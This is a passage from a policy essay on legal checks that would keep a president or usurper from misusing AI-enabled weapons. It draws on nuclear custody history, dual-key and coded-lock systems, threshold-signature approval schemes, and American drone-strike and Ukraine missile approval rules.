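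Checking software takes less travel. An auditor can compute the hash of the code on a drone and compare it with the approved version in minutes. Auditors who came every three months would usually catch a program office that had installed unapproved code for convenience, but a usurper could install different code and use it between visits. Each system could instead send the auditors an automatic report of its software every day. The executive could block or fake those reports, so the auditors would need to control the device that sends them. The law should also treat a missing report as a breach that suspends the approval.

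## Approval before activation

Approval before activation builds the check into the weapon. A fielded weapon cannot use force until several institutions have each supplied their part of a permission. If one of them does nothing, the weapon stays locked without anyone having to win a lawsuit. By contrast, a drone with unapproved software still works after an auditor reports it.

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of locks that require approval before activation. Most of the American record concerns agencies that all answered to the president, so it is better evidence of whether locks can restrain generals and allies than of whether they can restrain a president.

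### Civilian custody of American warheads

In the 1940s, the United States controlled the use of its atomic bombs by deciding who kept them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bombs from the army, which had built them, to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new agency run by five civilians. The armed forces could get one only if the president ordered the commission to hand it over. In April 1947 there were about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

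The generals wanted custody of the bombs. General Kenneth Nichols argued in a 1948 memorandum that when a single function is "controlled by two masters" there is "room for failure to act", because of confusion rather than ill will. He also thought soldiers could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. The commission's scientists replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, also distrusted the military's enthusiasm for using them.

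After the Berlin blockade began in June 1948, President Truman sent bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. In July, the defense secretary asked him to transfer custody of the bombs to the military. Truman refused and said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities.

Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, then gave up civilian custody a piece at a time.

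| Year | What the commission gave up |
| --- | --- |
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts of bombs, for bases in Britain and Guam and for aircraft carriers |
| 1951 | A small number of complete weapons, sent to Guam |
| 1953 | Enough nuclear cores to match the non-nuclear parts already overseas |
| 1956 | All its finished weapons, automatically, if a commander declared a defense emergency |
| 1957 | Civilian custodians at the bases, whom military officers replaced |
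| 1959 | The largest weapons at the bases, which it had kept until then |

The 1950 arrangement was close to a two-part lock. The armed forces held the casings and civilians held the cores, so neither could cause a nuclear explosion alone. The arrangement lasted about three years for most weapons overseas.

In 1955 Eisenhower tried something similar for the most powerful nuclear weapons. The armed forces could keep them at their bases, but nobody could insert a core without the approval and presence of a civilian custodian. The custodians depended mostly on the Defense Department's communications to reach their own headquarters. Senior commanders could order crews to load the weapons into aircraft without waiting for a transfer if they judged there was an emergency.

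A practice alert in June 1955 had exposed serious delays in handing weapons over, and the 1956 rule removed those delays by leaving the custodians no decision to make. Once a military commander declared an emergency and the news reached the custodians through military channels, they had to release the weapons. In 1960 the government tightened the rule a little. Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone higher could now order the transfer, and the order had to carry a code word that the commission and the Defense Department had chosen together. The code word proved that the order was genuine, but the custodian still had no right to refuse it, so the commission had no veto.

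The commission held less than 10 percent of the stockpile by 1961, according to its own summary. The White House aide Sam Belk forwarded that summary in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. The military took the commission's remaining share in 1967.

Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that no single decision ended civilian custody. The Cold War made presidents care more about speed, and later commissioners fought less hard for civilian custody than Lilienthal had. Engineers also moved from bombs with a removable core to sealed weapons, which left no separate part for a civilian to keep. Wellerstein doesn't think the technology forced the outcome, because engineers could have kept designing for separate custody if anyone had made that a priority. A law on AI weapons should therefore require the lock to be built into the design before the state buys the weapon.

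Even at its strongest, civilian custody was a weak form of approval. The president could end it by letter, and in 1951 Truman decided on the transfer to Guam before consulting the commission's chairman. The commission also relied on the military personnel it was supposed to check, and one commissioner called custody under these conditions "an empty concept". Around 1950, one storage site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who did the inspections, maintenance and guarding.

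### The two keys of the Thor missiles

Launching a Thor missile required the approval of a second government, which the president could not command. Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 of the missiles, armed with American warheads, from 1959 to 1963. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, while the British government faced criticism at home over its lack of control of American nuclear forces in Britain. In February 1958 the two governments agreed that any launch would be a joint decision.

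Twigge and Scott (2000) recount in *The Other Other Missiles of October* that a launch needed a British and an American officer, each with a separate key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. The British officer received orders through the Air Ministry, and the American officer received them through the US Strategic Air Command. Neither government could dismiss the other's officer, so each had a real veto.

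The arrangement came under the same pressure for speed as civilian custody. The first plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, but the missiles would then have taken 24 to 57 hours to make ready, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already attached. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the two sides decided to attach the warheads. An American official had objected that the United States could hardly claim exclusive custody of a warhead on another country's missile when its only real control was one of the two keys.

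The British veto was stronger than the American one. Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. They are less sure about the American veto, since that officer worked among British crews. A key-holder who is alone at another institution's base depends on a well-built lock more than his colleagues do, and the Thor system had a technical weakness. It came to light in 1960, when a British officer armed a missile by accident, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in every missile.

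Britain had a key to the Thor missiles partly because it owned them. Hansard (1983) records that when a peer asked what an equivalent arrangement would cost for American cruise missiles, the government replied that Britain had owned and manned Thor, and estimated what it would cost Britain to provide 160 cruise missiles itself. A legislature or a state governor will not own the army's robots, so only a statute can give them a key.

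### Coded locks and the always/never dilemma

American nuclear weapons in Europe posed a similar problem on a larger scale. Members of a congressional committee who toured NATO bases around 1960 found allied aircraft on the runway with live American bombs, sometimes with a single American sentry to stop an unauthorized takeoff. The committee's complaints led weapons scientists to work on a lock inside the bomb, later called a permissive action link, that keeps the weapon from working until someone enters a code.

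President Kennedy ordered these locks on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His order covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those of American forces. He received an estimate of about $23 million, with the work finished by August 1964.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things such a lock might do: stop a mentally ill individual, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or keep a weapon useless after an organized group or a foreign power seized it. Each was technically harder than the one before. He thought the available equipment would probably stop the individual and would deter the troops, but that stopping an organized group needed more research. A drafter has to choose among the same aims. A usurper resembles the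 organized group, so a lock that stops only careless or rogue soldiers isn't enough.

Wiesner also pointed out that the code could be held at any level of command. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been without a lock. That made the locks acceptable to people who worried about speed, but it also meant that the locks did not determine who had the power to use the weapon.

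The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma (Narang 2020). Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they order it to and never to work otherwise, but measures that help with one often harm the other. Storing the Thor missiles' warheads separately would have made an unauthorized launch very difficult, but it would also have made an authorized launch impossible for at least a day. Narang adds that some states cannot risk their weapons failing in the worst case, and may loosen their controls as a crisis develops.

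Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, for stricter civilian control than ordinary weapons need. The three demands conflict when commanders receive authority in advance. From Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's, up to seven senior commanders had permission to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without a fresh order, for example if an attack had cut off the president. A commander can use such permission only if he holds the code and everything else he needs to give a valid order, but then the people below him could not tell an improper order from a proper one. Feaver and Geers think this risk is tolerable only if the commanders have complete integrity.

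### The Minuteman zeros

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the US Air Force had installed the required locks on its Minuteman nuclear missiles but set the code to eight zeros, which every crew knew, and left it unchanged until 1977. He thought his superiors had worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one.

The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether the code to enable Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros. The military answered that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

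Blair (2015) responded with documents. A 1973 manual gave eight zeros as the normal setting of the panel that unlocked the missiles, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The 1978 checklist did. The Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 describes removing the code from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order. By Blair's account, the command made the change because it wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty and needed a technical safeguard to make up for having only one person awake.

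These documents support Blair's main point that until 1977 a crew needed nothing from outside to unlock its missiles. The denial could still be literally true if the Air Force did not regard the zeros as a code. Blair's claim that the zeros violated the spirit of Kennedy's order is weaker, because the order covered weapons in NATO commands. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on whether to lock the Minuteman at all, according to the archive's description of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

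An inspector in 1973 would have found the unlocking panel in place in every launch center. A statute therefore has to specify who holds each part of the code and forbid the unit that has the weapon from holding enough of the code to unlock it.

Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the Minuteman codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. Both belong to the Defense Department, and the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Proposals to involve other officials in that decision concern the approval of each use. Control of Thor by two governments came closer to multi-institution approval than anything the United States has applied to its own missiles.

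### Permissions that expire and stay in one place

A drone is easier to lock well than a 1962 bomb was, because it already has a computer, a clock and a way to find its position. Permission to activate it can be a short message listing the units, software version, area and period it covers. Each approving institution adds a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. The weapon stores the public keys, so it can check the message by itself.

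An expiry date is the most useful thing to add to an activation approval. Revoking an open-ended permission requires sending the weapon a message, which a usurper can refuse to pass on, but a permission with an expiry date ends without his cooperation. The drafter still has to decide how long it should last.

| Length of each permission | Signings for a 30-day operation | Longest a weapon stays armed after a signer withdraws |
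| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 30 | 1 day |
| 3 days | 10 | 3 days |
| 7 days | 5 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 1 | 30 days |

Three days is reasonable for most operations abroad, but one day is better in an American city, because a coup may need only a few days and the signers are nearby.

Geographic limits also have a nuclear precedent. In 1955 Eisenhower allowed the largest weapons only on ships and in areas under full American control. A drone can be limited by a geofence, and if the boundary is part of the signed message, an officer needs new signatures to move it. Enemy jamming often leaves a drone without a reliable position, and then the always/never dilemma returns. A legislature may accept a drone that continues with less accurate navigation over a foreign battlefield, but at home a machine that has lost its position should be unable to fire.

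A threshold signature lets any k of n key-holders approve a message together, while fewer than k cannot. It builds on a method for splitting a secret among several people, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. Three people each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

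Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic in which values wrap around. A threshold signature extends Shamir's method so that nobody has to reconstruct the secret key, and no office or safe contains all of it. Each holder uses a share to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into a valid whole.

### How many keys, and how many must turn

The choice of k and n makes the always/never dilemma quantitative. Suppose each of three key-holders is reachable in time with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All three are reachable with probability 0.95³, or 85.7 percent. Exactly two are reachable with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 13.5 percent, since any of the three could be the missing one. At least two are therefore reachable 99.3 percent of the time.

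The same arithmetic gives the danger on the "never" side. Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance, again independent of the others, of having been bribed, threatened or replaced by a usurper. The usurper then controls all three holders with probability 0.1 percent and at least two with probability 2.8 percent. For a rule that requires k of n holders, the probability that he controls enough of them is the sum, over each i from k to n, of the number of ways to choose i holders from n times p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where p is the chance that he controls any one holder.

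| Signatures required | Enough holders reachable | Enough holders compromised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.05% |

The fleet of 1,300 attack drones needed 65 activations. If all three approvers had to sign off, about nine of those activations would fail because someone didn't answer. The expected number of failures drops to about half of one if any two approvers are enough. Commanders would not tolerate nine failures, so requiring everyone's signature tends to lead people to bypass the approval or tape the code to the wall.

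Approval by four of five holders is easier to reach than approval by three of three, and harder to corrupt than either rule with three holders. But the figures of 0.95 and 0.1 are assumptions, and nobody has data to estimate the chance that a president's nominee would help him seize power. The comparison between rules is more reliable than any one number, but it depends on the holders acting independently.

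The holders are no longer independent if one person appoints them all. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a president has filled all three posts with loyalists, and that otherwise each holder has a separate 5.3 percent chance of being compromised. Each holder's overall risk is still about 10 percent. But the chance that all three are compromised is now 5 percent, fifty times as high as before, and the chance that at least two are is 5.8 percent. Requiring three signatures instead of two therefore adds almost no protection, nor does adding a fourth and fifth holder picked by the same president. If the president has time to dismiss everyone who refuses, the chance that all the holders are compromised approaches 100 percent.

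This is what went wrong with the commission's custodians once military officers took over the job, and it is why the under secretaries who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 together count as roughly one key. Communication with the keyholders has the same weakness. If they all rely on the Pentagon's network, a single failure cuts them all off, and a usurper can cause that failure. The Thor missile arrangement was better in this respect because it used two chains of orders.

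Approval is also easier to get if the executive holds a key. If the president has one of three keys and two are enough, he needs only one of the other two holders to agree, and his chance of getting approval rises from 2.8 to 19 percent. The executive will be requesting the activation anyway, so its signature should not count toward the required number.

American law limits who the other keyholders can be. A key for one house of Congress, or for a committee chair, would probably be unconstitutional under INS v. Chadha. A key for the Government Accountability Office is also doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that Congress cannot give executive tasks to an official it can remove, and Congress can remove the head of that office. Congress can still pass a law that opens a period during which permissions can be granted. For weapons used inside the country, governors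 and federal judges are good candidates for keys. Earlier presidents appointed most of the judges, and judges already approve search warrants at short notice.

An activation clause could read:

> An autonomous weapon system may not enter a mode in which it can use force until it has verified a permission signed by the executive and by the number of outside institutions this Act requires. The permission must state the units and their number, the software version, the area, and an end time no more than 72 hours after signature. No person may have appointed, or be able to remove or direct, more than one of the outside signers. No unit may hold enough keys to sign for itself.

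### Weapons without a link, and weapons that never switch off

A signed message has to reach the weapon only once, before the mission. If the weapon needed a continuous connection instead, an enemy could disarm the whole fleet by jamming the signal, and commanders would soon demand, with good reason, drones that ignored the lock. American missile submarines had a similar problem because they are hard to reach under water, and they relied on crew procedures instead of coded locks until the 1990s.

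An isolated fleet also can't be told that a signer has withdrawn approval. This hardly matters for a drone that flies for a few hours, but an undersea vehicle on a three-month patrol needs a three-month permission, and the approvers have no control over it during that time. Long permissions should cover only narrow missions in limited areas, far from the country's own cities, where no machine needs to spend months out of contact.

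Nuclear locks have also had an easier job in some respects. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no permissive action link has ever had to open under fire. The record on preventing unauthorized use is good, though nobody can say how much of that is due to the locks. The evidence that they open when authorized comes only from exercises. Locks on attack drones would have to open many times in a single campaign, and soldiers would quickly learn how often they failed.

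A warhead is also very hard to replace, so a general without the code cannot order a new one from another factory. But a government that can print drones in containers can make some with no lock, and whoever issues the software updates may be able to change the lock on thousands of machines at once. An activation lock therefore depends on the approvals at purchase and fielding, on inspectors who can count and test the machines, and on keeping the power to update the lock away from the unit that uses the weapon.

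Some AI systems have no moment of activation. A ship's missile defense may run for a whole voyage, and software that recommends targets may never stop. If activation happens once and lasts for years, approving it is much like approving fielding. A drafter can partly solve this by requiring approval for a change of mode. A guard robot could patrol and film continuously but need approval before its weapon would work.

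Ship defenses need a standing permission because they have seconds to act. Eisenhower gave similar advance authority in 1956 for the use of nuclear weapons in air defense. Feaver and Geers find the case for advance authority much stronger for defensive weapons than for offensive ones, since defensive weapons must act fast and their unauthorized use is less likely to start a wider war. The law should define such permissions by target, such as missiles and uncrewed aircraft, because the word "defensive" would also cover a robot that shoots people who approach the presidential palace.

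Targeting software is harder to lock because it never fires anything and its output spreads through ordinary computers. Where the software passes targets to a weapon without further human action, a lock can cover that link. For its other uses, the realistic control is a record that outsiders can read. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI, and that software automatically report suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. This would notify the court or committee but not give it a veto.

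## Approval of each use

An activation permission covers every shot a weapon fires until the permission expires. Over three days, one drone unit might hit a missile launcher, an empty barn and a bus under the same permission. Only approval of each use happens late enough for the approver to know what the target is.

Confirmation by a commander or operator leaves the decision with the people who want the strike, so it is not multi-institution approval. Congress debated that kind of confirmation in 2026. Governments have rarely required outside consent to each strike, and most of the evidence comes from rules that required several departments of one government to agree.

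### What a commander would have to sign

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) on 8 June 2026. The bill would require the defense secretary to identify a "designated commander" who is legally accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" and has the final say over the use of force. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones that use AI.

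The HALO Act defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the weapon. In a Middle Eastern war, that could be the four-star head of Central Command, who would then answer for thousands of engagements he never saw. The bill's wording, "class of engagements," allows this, so the bill is closer to approval of activation than to approval of each use.

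It does set useful limits. A weapon would have to finish its engagements within a fixed time and area and against a fixed set of targets, or stop. It would need the commander's review before attacking unauthorized targets or widening the area. The list of actions that need review also includes any action "contravening applicable law", which is a drafting mistake because it implies that the commander's review could make such an action acceptable.

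The bill's strictest rule would allow an uncrewed weapon that lost its radio link to attack only targets that an operator had already selected. This would limit the military value of autonomy. CSIS notes that most of today's drones become useless when jamming cuts them off from their operators, and armies want autonomy largely to get around this. Under the rule, a jammed drone could still attack the tank its operator had picked, but it could not look for another.

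Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, two Democrats and a Republican, followed in July with the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the Pentagon's procedures to provide "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the military chose to kill with such a system. Because of the "or", oversight alone would meet the requirement, and a person who only watches a screen is providing oversight.

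For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would also have to verify every target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence." This is sensible. If one program mistakes a water truck for a rocket launcher, a second program trained on similar images may well do the same, while an observer on the ground probably won't. But the wording is loose enough for a lawyer to argue that a second AI program is "a secondary source", and that a drone video counts as other data even if software selected the clip. The bill also doesn't state that the check must come before the strike. If it must, no weapon outside the exemption could pick its own targets for five years, and the Pentagon would surely prefer a different reading.

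The exemption covers American missile defense systems and any other system that intercepts missiles or munitions used against the United States or its forces. Crews under missile attack need some such exemption, but some of the best-known mistakes have involved defensive weapons. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and killed its two crew members. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide. Limiting the exemption to uncrewed targets would at least oblige the army to build in some way of telling them from crewed aircraft.

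The bill would also require a report within a year on how far its rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. The report would be valuable because public figures on delay are scarce. Congress ought to ask in the same report how many mistaken targets the second source caught, so that it learns the rule's benefits as well as its drawbacks.

Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that the bill raises the right question but that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last." The Senate committee's draft defense act raises a similar concern. Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) quote an expert's warning that human oversight must be "meaningful rather than ceremonial." The Arms Control Association reports that the committee would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could eventually show whether operators were catching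 problems.

None of these texts gives anyone outside the Defense Department a veto, so they would do more to prevent accidents than to stop a president who wanted an unlawful strike.

### Who approved American drone strikes

The United States has tried to make several agencies agree before it kills a particular person. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) governed strikes on suspected terrorists outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities". The Obama administration released a redacted copy in 2016.

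An agency that wanted to kill someone wrote a profile of him, including gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. Its general counsel checked that the strike would be lawful, and the National Counterterrorism Center wrote a separate assessment. The file then went to the deputy heads of the CIA and of departments including State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security. They considered whether the man posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and how the strike would affect relations in the region. The heads of the agencies, known as principals, then gave their positions.

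If the principals agreed unanimously, the head of the agency that had nominated the target could approve the killing once the president knew of it. The president decided if the target was a "U.S. person", or if the principals disagreed and the agency still wanted to go ahead. A single principal therefore could not block a strike. The rules also said that they did not limit the president's power to authorize strikes outside them.

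The agencies approved each name, and the government reviewed it once a year. At the moment of the strike, only the agency carrying it out judged whether it had "near certainty" that the target was there and that no noncombatant would be hurt. If an approved target appeared briefly in circumstances the plan hadn't covered, the agency could take a special plan to the president, with as much consultation as time allowed. Congress was notified of new plans and strikes, and received an update on the approved names at least every three months.

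President Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). An agency could now propose a "persistent campaign" and specify which level of official or commander would approve the strikes. The president had to approve the plan in certain cases, such as when the agency wanted to attack a new terrorist group. Otherwise deputies could approve it, and officials in Washington then did not have to consider each name. The new rules kept the "near certainty" standard for protecting noncombatants.

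President Biden moved the decision back to the president in October 2022, when he signed the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Under the memorandum, the president approved a plan for each country and each named target, decided on exceptions, and had an expedited route for urgent cases. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules.

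| Rules | Who approved a named target | Exceptions to the plan | First report on a strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Agency head if the principals were unanimous, otherwise the president | President | Within 48 hours |
| 2017, restored in 2025 | Whoever the approved campaign plan specified | Same review as a campaign plan | Within 14 days of the end of the operation or campaign |
| 2022 | President | President | Within 48 hours |

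CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that, at a February 2025 meeting with US Africa Command, Hegseth had also signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to choose targets. A senior defense official told CBS that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

CBS also describes the process for Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, before the written rules. Seven decision-makers had to approve a strike, and one dissent stopped it. One of the seven was the government of the country where the strike would take place. It was the only approver in these systems that an American president could neither command nor dismiss. The 2022 memorandum still called for the host government's consent, but allowed a strike without it if the strike had another basis in international law.

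All of these rules came from the president, so a president could revoke them without anyone else's approval. They also bound only his subordinates. According to the 2026 White House report, Trump himself ordered the strikes on alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific under his constitutional authority as commander in chief.

### Delay and civilian deaths

The best figure on delay comes from a classified 2013 Pentagon study that The Intercept published in 2015. In Yemen and Somalia, getting the president's approval for a target took an average of 58 days, after which the military had 60 days to strike. A 58-day wait is hard to reconcile with a claim that the threat was imminent, but it also shows that many of these decisions could wait. When a target hides for years, several agencies have time to read the file.

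Commanders found the later versions slow too. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that Washington's heavy involvement had slowed responses to time-sensitive targets. Wes Bryant, an Air Force special operations veteran, told The Spokesman-Review that strikes and raids had been "caught at chokepoints". Neither said how many targets were missed.

Strike counts move with the approval rules, though in Somalia they would probably have changed somewhat even if the rules had not. After Trump loosened control, Africa Command declared 35 strikes there in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. On his first day in January 2021, Biden required White House approval for strikes outside war zones, and the command declared none in Somalia for six months. But Trump had pulled most American troops out of the country just before that lull. The total rose from about ten in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, but Somali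 forces had also begun an offensive against Islamic State around the end of 2024.

The evidence on civilian deaths is patchier. Shyam Raman, Paul Lushenko and Sarah Kreps estimated in 2022 that the "near certainty" standard had cut civilian casualties in Pakistan by about 12 a month, or two per strike. They measured the effect of a stricter standard of proof, which a single careful commander could also apply, so their estimate is not evidence that the number of people who signed caused the whole reduction.

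Extra approvals don't help when every approver relies on the same wrong information. In January 2015, an American strike near the Afghan–Pakistani border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, whom hundreds of hours of surveillance had failed to detect. Urgent approvals have also failed. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, commanders who believed they were watching a car bomb killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They had followed the car for about eight hours, and an Air Force investigation blamed confirmation bias, meaning they interpreted everything they saw as support for what they already believed. An outsider assigned to question their judgment during those eight hours might have helped.

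Approval rules also push strikes toward the categories they exempt. Under Biden, many of the strikes in Somalia were in defense of partner troops, and according to CBS the regional command can generally approve such strikes without the White House. The 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen was also carried out as self-defense. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, counted at least 224 civilians killed in the eight-week campaign, compared with 258 in all American action in Yemen from 2002 to 2024.

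Any of these totals could be wrong. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman 2026) examines reports of strikes that American officials deny, and New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* examines whether Africa Command's numbers can be trusted. The government admitted to between 64 and 116 noncombatant deaths outside war zones from 2009 to 2015, while outside groups estimated about 200 to 900. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Hegseth has since removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm, so official counts are unlikely to improve.

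### Washington's veto over Ukraine's missiles

In the American reviews of Ukraine's missile strikes, unlike under the drone rules, the side that wanted to fire had no authority over the side that could refuse. Ukraine depended on American missiles, and even the British Storm Shadow relied on American data to hit targets in Russia.

In 2024 the United States used this power mainly through general permissions. In May President Biden allowed Ukraine to fire shorter-range American rockets at Russian forces attacking from just across the border near Kharkiv. Ukraine spent months asking to use ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometers, on Russian territory. Biden agreed in November, and Ukraine fired them into the Bryansk region two days later. Most of the time was therefore spent on deciding the policy, and very little on the individual target.

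American officers could also control single shots. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Ukrainian crews needed an electronic key card to fire American HIMARS rockets, and that the officers could deactivate the card at any time.

In 2025 the Pentagon began reviewing Ukraine's requests individually. In August The Wall Street Journal reported that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had designed a procedure giving Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the final say over long-range strikes into Russia, and that the Pentagon had rejected at least one request to use ATACMS missiles. In October the newspaper reported that this authority had moved to General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander in Europe, and that Ukraine had resumed Storm Shadow strikes inside Russia. Trump called that report false. In November Ukraine announced that it had again fired ATACMS into Russia.

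The veto worked because the missiles were scarce and each one risked a clash with a nuclear power, so both governments could give a single shot serious attention. But Ukraine also built its own long-range drones, which it could use without permission. On 1 June 2025 it used 117 small drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Ukrainian officials said they had not told Washington beforehand. If a law requires approval of each shot from only one kind of weapon, an army that dislikes the veto will buy another kind.

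### A court for strikes

In 2013 several American politicians suggested that judges should approve drone strikes. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the intelligence committee, said she would consider creating a court modeled on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, proposed a panel of experts within the executive branch instead, because he thought judges were unsuited to the work.

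James Robertson, a retired judge who had served on the surveillance court, opposed the idea. He argued that federal courts decide disputes between parties and do not advise the government on whether it may kill someone. The law professor Stephen Vladeck preferred to let victims' families sue for damages after a strike. Such suits would not slow an operation and would let judges hear both sides, but they would come too late for the victim.

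A strike court would have the same structure as the 2013 rules. A judge could spend several weeks examining whether a man belonged to a terrorist group, but could not tell whether he was in a particular car on a given afternoon. The court would therefore approve the man as a target and leave the decision to launch to the agency.

From 1979 to 2012, the surveillance court received more than 33,900 applications and refused 11, or about one in 3,000. Critics of the model conclude from this record that judges who meet in secret and hear only the government end up approving requests automatically.

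Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge in 2013, answered that the number of refusals does not reflect most of the judges' work. The government submits a draft, the court's lawyers and judges raise problems, and the government changes or withdraws it. Over three months that year, the court found that 24.4 percent of applications had undergone substantive changes. Later annual figures fit his account fairly well. Of 1,614 applications in 2017, the court granted 1,147 as submitted, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 outright.

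The modifications prove that the judges read the applications, but not that they could catch a false one. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, contained 17 significant errors and omissions. The court had approved all four. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI had no supporting file for four of them, and he found apparent errors in all of the other 25.

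A low refusal rate could therefore mean that applicants are careful, that judges negotiate well, or that applicants have misled the judges. To distinguish these cases, a statute could require auditors to compare the files for a random sample of approved strikes with the raw intelligence. It could also pay a lawyer with a security clearance to argue against each application, as the surveillance court has sometimes allowed since 2015.

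In domestic policing, a judge's approval of force against a named person would be closer to an ordinary warrant, but it would help only when there is time to get it. In 2016, Dallas police talked with the gunman for about two hours before they killed him with a robot, which was long enough to telephone a judge. A patrol robot facing someone with a raised gun would not have that time. A law could avoid this problem by leaving the decision to use force in such cases to human officers.

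### Certifying a nuclear order

Nuclear weapons are used so rarely that even a laborious approval of each use adds no daily work. In *The President and the Bomb*, a 2018 article in Foreign Affairs, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that a president's order to use nuclear weapons is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. The requirement would not apply to retaliation for a nuclear attack, when missiles might land within half an hour of launch and leave the president only a few minutes to decide.

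Their purpose was to stop an impulsive or confused order, and the plan looks good for that because the president would have to persuade two officials. It is a weaker check on a determined president, who could fire them and ask their deputies. In 2018 a group of scientists that included Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright suggested requiring the agreement of the vice president and the speaker of the House instead, neither of whom the president can fire. But requiring the speaker's agreement would raise the constitutional doubts that *INS v. Chadha* and *Bowsher v. Synar* create for any approval power that Congress holds.

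Bills by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further and forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. They would require approval from a separate institution, and a first strike would rarely be so urgent that Congress could not meet. But a public debate would warn the enemy, who might then strike first.

### A thousand strikes a day

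The same procedure needs far more staff time at the pace of a conventional war. If an army makes 1,000 strikes a day and three institutions each spend ten minutes reviewing every one, the reviews take 500 hours a day, a full eight-hour shift for about 63 people. The figure of 1,000 is realistic, since American forces used AI targeting tools against more than that many targets on the first day of the Iran war.

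| Strikes a day | Minutes per review | Reviewer-hours a day, three institutions | People on eight-hour shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 3,000 | 375 |
| 3,300 | 10 | 1,650 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 625 |

The real staff would be larger, because filling 63 places every day would take about 88 people working five days a week. Strikes also come in bursts. If half of the thousand arrived for review in the first four hours, each institution would need 21 reviewers working at once without a break, and any delay would hold up the reviews after it.

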